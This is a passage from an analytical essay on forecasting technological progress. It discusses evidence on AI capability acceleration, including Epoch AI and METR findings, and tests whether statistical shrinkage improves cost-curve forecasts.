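As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ gives slower growth, and a negative one gives faster growth, with a doubling time that shrinks by 0.693 · |λ| years every year. If λ were −0.1, a technology that doubles its performance every two years today would, a decade from now, double it every 1.3 years. After 29 years the doubling time would reach zero and the formula would give infinite performance, called a finite-time singularity.

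All six series had a statistically significant negative λ. Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlation between nearby years, so they did not treat a long run above the trend as many separate pieces of evidence. They could not date the singularities with any useful precision, and they pointed out that growth has to break down before it reaches one.

Other curves fitted about as well as the hyperbola. Two exponentials joined at a breakpoint scored slightly better on five of the six series, after a penalty for extra parameters. Ray Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, came close behind. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, but the curves diverge widely beyond the range of the data. The study therefore gives strong evidence that rates of progress rose over a century, but very little evidence about how they will change next.

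Nagy and colleagues also judged the curves on the same data they had fitted them to, a weakness of most curve fitting. Their 2013 hindcasts did not fix this, because none of the six formulas they compared was a hyperbola.

An appendix gives a reason why progress might take any of these shapes. An innovation often needs many components, and it arrives only when the last one is ready. When many events are roughly independent, the date of the last one tends to follow one of three standard distributions. With some assumptions about cost, one distribution gives exponential progress, one slower progress, and one the hyperbola. This explains how acceleration could happen, but it can't be used to predict which technologies should accelerate.

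### Reasoning models and a break in the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers a few years instead of a century, but its test is stricter. Epoch AI ran a hindcast on four measures of AI capability. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of the data and checked each curve's predictions for the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process.

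The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Two straight lines best described the first three measures, one for reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

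WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

The findings held under four ways of choosing which models to include. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any had come out. The test is good evidence that the rate changed, but not that anyone could have predicted the change from the curve.

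The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on these tasks by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much. None of the four measures includes cost.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online post, estimates that METR's horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, a log rate of 2.30, compared with 1.19 between 2019 and 2025. It cautions that some of this acceleration may be a temporary effect of models using more computing power when answering.

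### The pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI might be speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which includes models the company has not released.

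Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out METR's figures:

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
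| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as in the previous two. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. These figures apply to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more for the cause of the change than for its size.

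The public scores can be read less dramatically. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. Each company's progress doubled in speed once, and the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have reached the same step later than OpenAI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also reports outside estimates that Anthropic's large Mythos model was on the public index's existing post-2024 trend.

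dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step with no change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule that out. That argument is convincing against a jump with no change of slope. It is less convincing against nostalgebraist's reading, which includes a change of slope and disputes only its cause.

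The cause matters for whether the fast pace lasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help AI must be giving. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, the efficiency gains have to come two to three times as fast.
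2. Finding those gains takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months, the required boost is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

On this account, the boost AI gives researchers has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it stopped growing, progress would slow towards its old rate. If it grew quickly enough, progress would accelerate again, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Progress would stay at a constant fast rate only if the boost grew at the right speed in between, so a constant fast rate is a convenient central forecast but not an especially likely outcome.

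### S-curves in products and in whole technologies

The opposite worry is that fast progress is the steep middle of an S-curve and will slow down. Some readers of Farmer and Lafond's graphs see lines that level off. They suspect that apparent exponentials are stacks of S-curves, in which each technology improves quickly, slows down and then benefits from cheaper inputs from elsewhere. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts slightly overestimated progress at the longest horizons, which is at most weak evidence that progress levels off.

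Singh, Triulzi and Magee argue in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that S-curves describe components and product generations, while whole technologies improve exponentially over the long run. One firm's disk drives may stop improving, but another firm's newer design takes over, and the record-breaking drives stay on the exponential trend. Clayton Christensen studied disk-drive components in the early 1990s and found that the flattening was specific to individual firms. Rebecca Henderson found in 1995 that a slowdown in the improvement of the light-based alignment equipment used to print chips did not persist. Singh and colleagues add that a noisy exponential trend will contain short stretches that look like S-curves.

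This reply works well for technologies with decades of data, but it leaves problems for AI. One is that constant rates are hard to reconcile with the 2011 study, which found that rates rose, using data Magee had helped collect. The explanation is probably that a rate can stay close to constant for a few decades and still drift over a century.

The other problem is deciding whether AI's five-year record describes a whole technology or one generation of it. Nearly all of the recent progress comes from transformers, trained with ever more computing power. If transformers are one generation, Magee's argument implies that something else will eventually replace them, but it gives no estimate of how long the gap between the two will be. The record for AI chips was flat in its first half, before mid-2024, and a forecaster who had seen only that half would have predicted a plateau.

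### Limits on money and hardware

Growth in AI's inputs is more firmly limited than growth in its ideas. Nagy and colleagues mention physical limits on computing and the cost of chip factories, which one investor estimated was doubling every three years. Spending on AI training has been growing much faster, at about 3.5-fold a year, and it can't keep growing at this rate for a decade. If a training run costs $100 million today, the same growth would bring it to $53 billion in five years and $28 trillion in ten, which is nearly the yearly output of the American economy.

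A fast rate could last for a year or two. According to Lorica, METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Limits on progress therefore matter little for forecasting costs next year, more for costs in five years, and much more for costs in ten.

The cost trend depends on how much spending drives progress. Under the earlier even split between experience and a time trend, AI's log rate would fall from 1.10 to 0.69 if companies stopped raising their budgets.

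### Pooling the S-curves of adoption

S-curves describe how many people use a technology much better than they describe how fast it improves. The number of households with a telephone has a limit, but the cost of a phone call can keep falling after every household has one. American milk had long since reached nearly everyone, but its log rate still averaged 0.02 over a 79-year record. The speed of adoption also depends on things that a cost series doesn't record, such as how long people take to build power lines or learn new habits.

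Wagenvoort and colleagues fitted S-curves to their 120 mature technologies, giving each technology its own speed but the same curve shape. They used the Bertalanffy–Richards family of curves, originally developed to describe biological growth. The logistic S-curve is symmetrical, but real diffusion is lopsided. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve has an extra parameter, β, that sets how lopsided it is, and they report that a single value of about 2/3 suits the whole collection. The curve explains nearly 95% of the variance.

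In hindcasts, the curve forecast better than the popular alternatives, and the ranges around its forecasts were about as wide as they should have been. But the collection contains only technologies that went on to mature, so the accuracy applies to technologies that succeed, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether a technology will.

Even with a known shape, the forecasts for young technologies are wide:

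| Forecast for 2050 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power, paper | about 85 petawatt-hours a year | 18 to 290 |
| Solar power, thesis | about 80 | 13 to 470 |
| Wind power, thesis | about 5 | 4 to 17 |

Eighty-five petawatt-hours would be about as much useful energy as the world consumes today. The top of the interval is 16 times the bottom in the paper and 36 times in the thesis. The intervals are this wide because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. For example, two logistic curves could both start at 1 unit and grow at an initial rate of about 0.30 a year, with ceilings of 100 and 200. After ten years they would be at 16.9 and 18.3, a gap that ordinary noise would hide. After twenty years they would be at 80 and 134.

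Wagenvoort found that standard fitting methods also tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. The same methods estimate growth and noise with little bias, so his correction uses the fitted curve to simulate many records. It refits each one, measures how far the refitted ceilings fall below the fitted curve's ceiling, and raises the original estimate accordingly. For electric vehicles and solar power, the correction implies that growth will last longer than the standard fits suggest.

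Anyone who fits an S-curve to AI use and announces a plateau is therefore likely to be too early. This finding is about use, so it should widen or shift a forecast of AI's cost only through Wright's law.

### How much to widen the AI forecast

The running example has a log rate of 1.10 from five yearly changes. Suppose its record is steady, with a known volatility of 0.20. If the rate stays constant, AI's cost falls 240-fold in five years, with an 80% band from 109-fold to 550-fold. As an illustration, each finding can be carried over to cost as if costs had changed pace in the same way as the measures behind it:

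1. If the rate doubles every 30 years, as a mild version of the 2011 result, the next five years average 1.23.
2. If the rate doubled at the end of 2024, as it did for reasoning models on some of Epoch AI's measures, two of the five recorded years were fast. An old rate of 0.79 and a new one of 1.57 give the average of 1.10.
3. If the rate rose 1.4-fold in October 2025, as METR found for all developers, only the last recorded year was fast, and the current rate is 1.43. With the 1.9-fold rise for Anthropic alone, it is 1.77.
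4. If spending stops growing after three years, and half of progress comes from experience, the five years average 0.94. If it stops now, the rate is 0.69.

The last column treats the gap between each of these rates and 1.10 as one standard deviation of uncertainty about the future rate. An acceleration raises the top of the band and also lowers the bottom, because a rate that has changed once can change again.

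| Finding | Rate over the next five years | Fall in cost | 80% band around the 240-fold forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.10 | 240-fold | 109-fold to 550-fold |
| Century-long acceleration | 1.23 | 480-fold | 75-fold to 800-fold |
| Epoch AI's doubling | 1.57 | 2,600-fold | 11-fold to 5,600-fold |
| METR, all developers | 1.43 | 1,250-fold | 26-fold to 2,300-fold |
| METR, Anthropic only | 1.77 | 7,000-fold | 3-fold to 19,000-fold |
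| Spending stops growing in three years | 0.94 | 108-fold | 65-fold to 920-fold |
| Spending stops growing now | 0.69 | 31-fold | 16-fold to 3,800-fold |

The Anthropic row is too wide for most purposes, since the cost of AI depends on every developer and the figure for all of them is lower. Epoch AI's row should also count for less, because one of its four measures didn't speed up and the others are scores. The spending row that assumes a stop today is hard to reconcile with what METR saw. An uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 in the rate seems reasonable and gives a range of roughly 20-fold to 3,000-fold.

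Farmer and Lafond's shared autocorrelation already allows for the changes of pace typical of their 53 technologies, but it would widen the forecast band for a steady record by only about a third in logs. An uncertainty of 0.4 in the rate more than triples that band. If AI's record is as noisy as their straight-line fit suggests, with a volatility of 0.86, the same uncertainty widens the band by only a quarter. A possible change in the rate therefore matters most for a forecaster with a steady record, who has the best statistical reason to trust AI's own trend.

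The amount of shrinkage depends even more on whether changes in the rate are permanent or temporary, as it did for the battery. If an uncertainty of 0.4 reflects permanent changes, the steady record still gives a current rate of 0.85, with a wider band. If it reflects temporary spells around a long-run rate, the weight on AI's own record falls from 0.75 to 0.12, the estimate falls to 0.23, and a thousandfold fall in cost takes 30 years instead of 8. The industry's faster trend on the public index has held for about two years, since reasoning models arrived. This favours a permanent change, but a single product generation lasts well over two years, so the faster trend could still be temporary.

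## Whether shrinkage improves forecasts

The early case for shrinkage rested on theory and a few small examples, such as one with 18 baseball players. Economists have since tested it on hundreds of series of house prices and consumer prices, where it did very well. Nobody appears to have run the same test on technologies' rates of progress. Shrinkage would probably make forecasts modestly more accurate for most technologies and less accurate for the fastest-improving ones.

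### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare ways of forecasting many series at once. Fitting a separate model to each series gives noisy estimates, though the noise falls as the series get longer. Fitting a single model to all the series ignores the real differences between them, and more years of data don't reduce the resulting error.

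If each technology has one constant rate, the average squared error in the estimated rate is K²/m for separate estimates and b² for complete pooling, where K is the volatility, m is the number of yearly changes and b is the between-technology spread. Separate rates therefore beat complete pooling on average once m exceeds K²/b². Pesaran and colleagues also test empirical Bayes, which estimates the group's average and spread from the data and then shrinks each series towards the average. With one rate per series, this is the shrinkage formula with weight W.

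For the AI example, the expected squared errors in the rate are as follows, if AI is an ordinary draw from the 53 technologies:

| AI's volatility | AI's own rate | Complete pooling | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 0.86 | 0.148 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Shrinkage has the lowest error in both rows, but only because the calculation assumes that AI belongs to the group.

Pesaran and colleagues ran simulations with 100 series each. The table gives the squared forecast error relative to separate models, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

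| Method and type of series | 20 periods | 50 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling, series differ only in level | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Empirical Bayes, series differ only in level | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Complete pooling, series differ widely | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Empirical Bayes, series differ widely | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Complete pooling works best when the series are short and similar, and does badly when they are long and different. Empirical Bayes was never worse than separate models on average, but its advantage over them almost disappears by 100 periods because each series then has enough data of its own.

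They then tested the methods on actual price data. One data set covers house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, and the other covers 187 categories of consumer prices. They forecast one period ahead (a quarter for houses, a month for consumer prices), each time using the latest 60 observations.

| Method | Average squared error relative to separate models | Share of series on which it beat separate models | Share of series on which it was the worst of eight methods |
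|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, complete pooling | 0.92 | 61% | 16% |
| House prices, empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% |
| Consumer prices, complete pooling | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Consumer prices, empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |

Separate models were the worst of the eight methods on 57% of the house-price series and 44% of the consumer-price series. Complete pooling made consumer-price forecasts worse for most categories, but it cut the average error by 12% because large gains on some categories outweighed smaller losses on many. The categories it made worse tend to be those that differ most from the average. Empirical Bayes cut the average error by about as much and almost never did badly.

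These tests used sixty observations, compared with five for AI, so the estimate for an unusual series could stay close to its own record. They also forecast only one period ahead, where errors in the estimated rate matter least. In the AI example with a volatility of 0.86, shrinkage would reduce the expected squared error of a one-year forecast by 14% and that of a ten-year forecast by 57%, if AI is an ordinary member of the group. The potential gain and the potential loss are therefore both larger than in the house-price test.

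Pesaran and colleagues also tried a fully Bayesian version, in which the forecaster must choose a prior for every quantity, including the spread. Its accuracy depended heavily on those priors.

### One rule for many series

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) compares "local" models, each fitted to one series, with "global" models, which apply a single forecasting rule to every series. Unlike complete pooling, a global model can give different series different forecasts, because its rule takes each series' own past as input.

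For cost curves, one such rule could set next year's log rate to 0.03 + 0.75 × the average rate over the past five years. The forecast is then 0.07 for a technology that has been improving at 0.05, and 0.86 for one that has been improving at 1.10. This is shrinkage with a weight of 0.75. A forecaster who fits the constant and the weight to all the series learns from past forecasts how much to shrink, and doesn't need to assume that rates follow a normal distribution.

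Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that some global rule can reproduce the forecasts of any set of local models, provided it can use each full series. They also derive a worst-case limit on how much a model's future errors can exceed its past ones, which rises with the number of candidate rules. Choosing among three formulas for each of 53 technologies gives 3⁵³ combinations, about 2 × 10²⁵, while a global model chooses one rule for all of them from a single list. With many series, a global model can therefore be quite complicated and still have a lower limit than a set of local models.

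For a single series, however, the local model has the better guarantee, because it has to fit only that series. A better guarantee doesn't always mean a smaller error, but someone who cares only about AI still can't rely on the argument from group averages.

Simple global rules beat the local benchmarks on nearly every standard collection of test series, including some with very mixed contents and one with only 56 series. On 617 monthly series, a global rule with 25 coefficients gave more accurate forecasts than local models with about 1,600 parameters in total. The local models generally fitted past data better but predicted the future less accurately.

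Pooled models lost to local models, which are fitted to each series separately, on one very mixed collection of 100,000 series with intervals ranging from hours to years. In that test, the pooled models could use only the last 12 values of each series. A neural network beat the local models when it was also given information about each series, such as how often the series was measured. A forecaster who pools chemicals with computer chips probably needs to give the model similar information about the technologies. The comparison also assumes that the series are independent, but many of the chemicals depend on the same raw materials, so 53 cost curves contain less information than 53 unrelated series would.

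### Tests on energy technologies

Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared structured surveys of experts with four statistical methods based on Moore's law or Wright's law. They checked forecasts made from various past years against costs in 2019. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the study covered six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

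The statistical forecasts were better overall. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case, which Meng and colleagues attribute to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces.

These errors underestimated progress, although forecasters usually worry that a fast record overstates future progress. *Clean technology cost projections* likewise reports that many projections for solar power and batteries remain too pessimistic. Shrinkage would not have helped much with solar modules, whose long-run rate of 0.10 is close to the group average of 0.11. For a technology improving faster than the average, shrinkage would have made a pessimistic forecast even more pessimistic.

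Six technologies provide little evidence, especially since the same policies affected several of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research centre that took part, reports that no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The study doesn't conclude that statistical methods always beat experts. It also provides little evidence about pooling, since it mainly compared experts with past trends.

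Sievert and colleagues (2024), whose study is described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, do pool learning rates. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, which experts can judge more reliably than future costs. They used the ratings to choose a range of learning rates from past technologies of the same type. When they tested the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging for shrinkage towards similar technologies, but wide ranges overlap easily. A stronger test would compare the method with each technology's own trend.

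A forecaster also has to decide which production to pool. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, finds that the same learning rate can give very different forecasts depending on whether experience with one design or region lowers costs in others. Suppose two designs have each produced 1 unit, and each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%. The first design's total then grows to 8 units while production of the second stops. If each design's cost depends only on its own production, the first's cost falls by 49% and the second's doesn't change. If both costs depend on combined production, which rises from 2 units to 9, both fall by 38%. Someone forecasting AI progress must likewise decide whether one company's experience lowers its rivals' costs.

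### Selection in the database

The group average depends on which technologies are in the group, and these 53 are not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond say they chose the series mainly by availability. The table shows how this and other kinds of selection probably affect a forecast for AI.

| Kind of selection | Effect on the data | Effect on the AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers used series that others had published | Probably too many successes, so the average is too high | Too fast |
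| 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals | The average is low for an information technology | Too slow |
| Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of 66 technologies | The average rises from about 0.09 to 0.11 | Slightly too fast |
| Failed technologies are missing | The average is too high | Too fast |
| People chose to study AI because it is fast | AI's own measured rate is probably too high | Too fast without shrinkage |

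Many of the chemical series also stop around 1970, before the oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Later data would probably have shown slower and more erratic progress in products made from oil. The chemicals' measured rates are therefore probably too high, even though including them may make the average too low for AI.

Farmer and Lafond kept a technology only if a one-sided test at the 10% level showed that its cost was falling. Whether a technology passes depends on how steadily its cost fell as well as how fast. Brazilian ethanol improved at 0.05 a year but failed the test because its price was erratic, while carbon black improved at only 0.01 a year and passed because its price fell steadily. The filter therefore also makes progress look more predictable than it is.

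The effect of failures missing from the data is harder to measure, but it could be large. Suppose the data left out 53 technologies whose costs never fell, one for each technology it includes. Adding them would lower the average rate to 0.054 and the spread to 0.12. At a volatility of 0.86, AI's estimated rate would then fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and the wait for a thousandfold fall in cost would grow from 28 years to 47. If AI's record were steady, the wait would grow only from 8 years to between 9 and 10.

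This probably overstates the problem for AI. Companies already sell AI products, so technologies that never reached the market are a poor comparison. The relevant missing cases are technologies that improved quickly for five years and then stalled. They may be missing because producers stopped making them, or because researchers had too few years of data to publish a cost curve.

The last row of the table shows the bias that shrinkage is meant to correct. If the group represents the population that AI came from, a forecaster who picked the fastest member doesn't need to discount its rate further, because the shrinkage formula already allows for extreme measurements being more likely to contain luck. Pesaran and colleagues found that empirical Bayes did well on extreme series, and they note that this agrees with the statistician Bradley Efron's 2011 work. The correction goes wrong if the group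 leaves out the kind of technology that AI is, because it then treats a real difference as luck.

The average is biased in both directions. It includes too many chemicals, which could plausibly halve AI's estimated rate at the high volatility, since shrinking towards information technologies gave 0.48 instead of 0.25. It also leaves out failed technologies, and correcting for that could lower the estimate by a similar proportion.

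### The group and its fastest member

Shrinkage can reduce the total error while increasing the error for the technology the forecaster cares about. Suppose 19 technologies each improve at a true rate of 0.10 and one improves at 1.10. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.20. The average rate is 0.15 and the variance of the true rates is 0.05, so shrinkage gives each technology's own measured rate a weight of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.04), or 0.56.

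For the fast technology, the average estimate is 0.15 + 0.56 · (1.10 − 0.15), or about 0.68, far below its true rate of 1.10. Shrinkage raises its expected squared error nearly fivefold, but the combined improvement for the other 19 technologies outweighs this.

| Method | Squared error, each slow technology | Squared error, fast technology | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rate | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
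| Shrinkage | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Shrinkage of at most one standard error | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The last row uses limited translation, Efron and Morris's name for the kind of cap they applied to Roberto Clemente's batting average. The forecaster shrinks each estimate as usual but never moves it more than a fixed number of standard errors, D, from the technology's own measured rate. If the group average is fixed, the expected squared error for any technology is then at most 1 + D² times that of its measured rate, so a cap of one standard error can at most double the expected squared error.

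In this example the cap even reduces the total error, because it rarely affects the slow technologies. For a group of technologies that fits the normal model well, the cap would raise the total error slightly.

At a volatility of 0.86, capping the shrinkage at one standard error raises AI's estimated rate from 0.25 to 0.72 and shortens the wait for a thousandfold fall in cost from 28 years to about 10. At a volatility of 0.20, the cap raises the rate from 0.85 to 1.01, and the wait is 7 years. The cap changes the estimate more when the data are noisier, which is also when a fast record is most likely to be luck. If AI's true rate were 0.25, the capped estimate would be almost three times too high. A heavy-tailed group distribution also shrinks extreme members less, but it takes into account how far each one is from the rest.

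### A hindcast for technology rates

Neither Nagy and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond shrank the rates in their hindcasts, and no published hindcast appears to compare shrunken rates with unshrunken ones on cost curves. The existing data would be enough to run one:

1. **Data.** Use all 66 technologies, including the 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped with hindsight.
2. **Dates.** Forecast from every year in which a technology has at least five earlier yearly changes, and look one, five and ten years ahead. Estimate the group's average and spread only from other technologies' data up to that year.
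3. **Methods.** Compare each technology's own rate, complete pooling, ordinary shrinkage, shrinkage on a logarithmic scale, shrinkage towards the technology's sector, and limited translation. Use five-change windows as well as longer ones.
4. **Scoring.** Divide the squared error in log cost by the technology's volatility squared, measured over its full record. Average within each technology first and then across technologies, so that long series such as milk don't dominate. Also report how often each method beats the technology's own rate, and how often its 80% bands contain the actual cost.

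The logarithmic method can't be applied directly to every measured rate, because a cost that rises over five years has a negative rate, which has no logarithm. The model should put the true rate on a logarithmic scale and leave the measurement error on the ordinary scale.

The results should report DNA sequencing and transistors separately. The forecaster should also leave each one out of the group average used to predict it, since a forecaster can't use a technology's later success to predict it. Transistors would provide forecasts from 32 starting years, but DNA sequencing from only seven.

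A rough calculation gives the error to expect from ordinary shrinkage. It assumes that each technology's full-record rate is its true rate and that the rate is estimated from five yearly changes with independent shocks. It takes the average and spread of rates from the full records of the other 52 improving technologies. The last column gives the squared error in the rate, relative to the error from using the technology's own record alone.

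| Technology | True rate | Average shrunk estimate | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Polystyrene | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Computer memory | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.4 |

Ordinary shrinkage does worse than the technologies' own records for all five fast technologies. Fast technologies tend to have noisy records, so the formula shrinks the rates that are furthest from the average the most. Putting the true rates on a logarithmic scale, with the measurement error left on the ordinary scale, would still give squared errors more than twice those of the technology's own record for transistors and more than three times for DNA sequencing. This is because a slower technology with equally noisy costs could have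 produced the same five changes. These figures are somewhat unfair to shrinkage, because the full-record rates also contain luck. For DNA sequencing, the standard error is 0.24 even after 12 yearly changes.

The hindcast would also need to account for people having become interested in AI because it was progressing quickly. At each date, the forecaster would pick the technology that had improved fastest over the previous five years and score only the forecast for that technology. If the technologies picked usually slowed down afterwards, that would be good evidence for shrinking AI's rate, whereas AI's own trend would deserve more trust if they usually kept improving as fast. The picks would mostly be DNA sequencing and the same few electronic products, so the result would depend on about five technologies, however many forecasts were scored.
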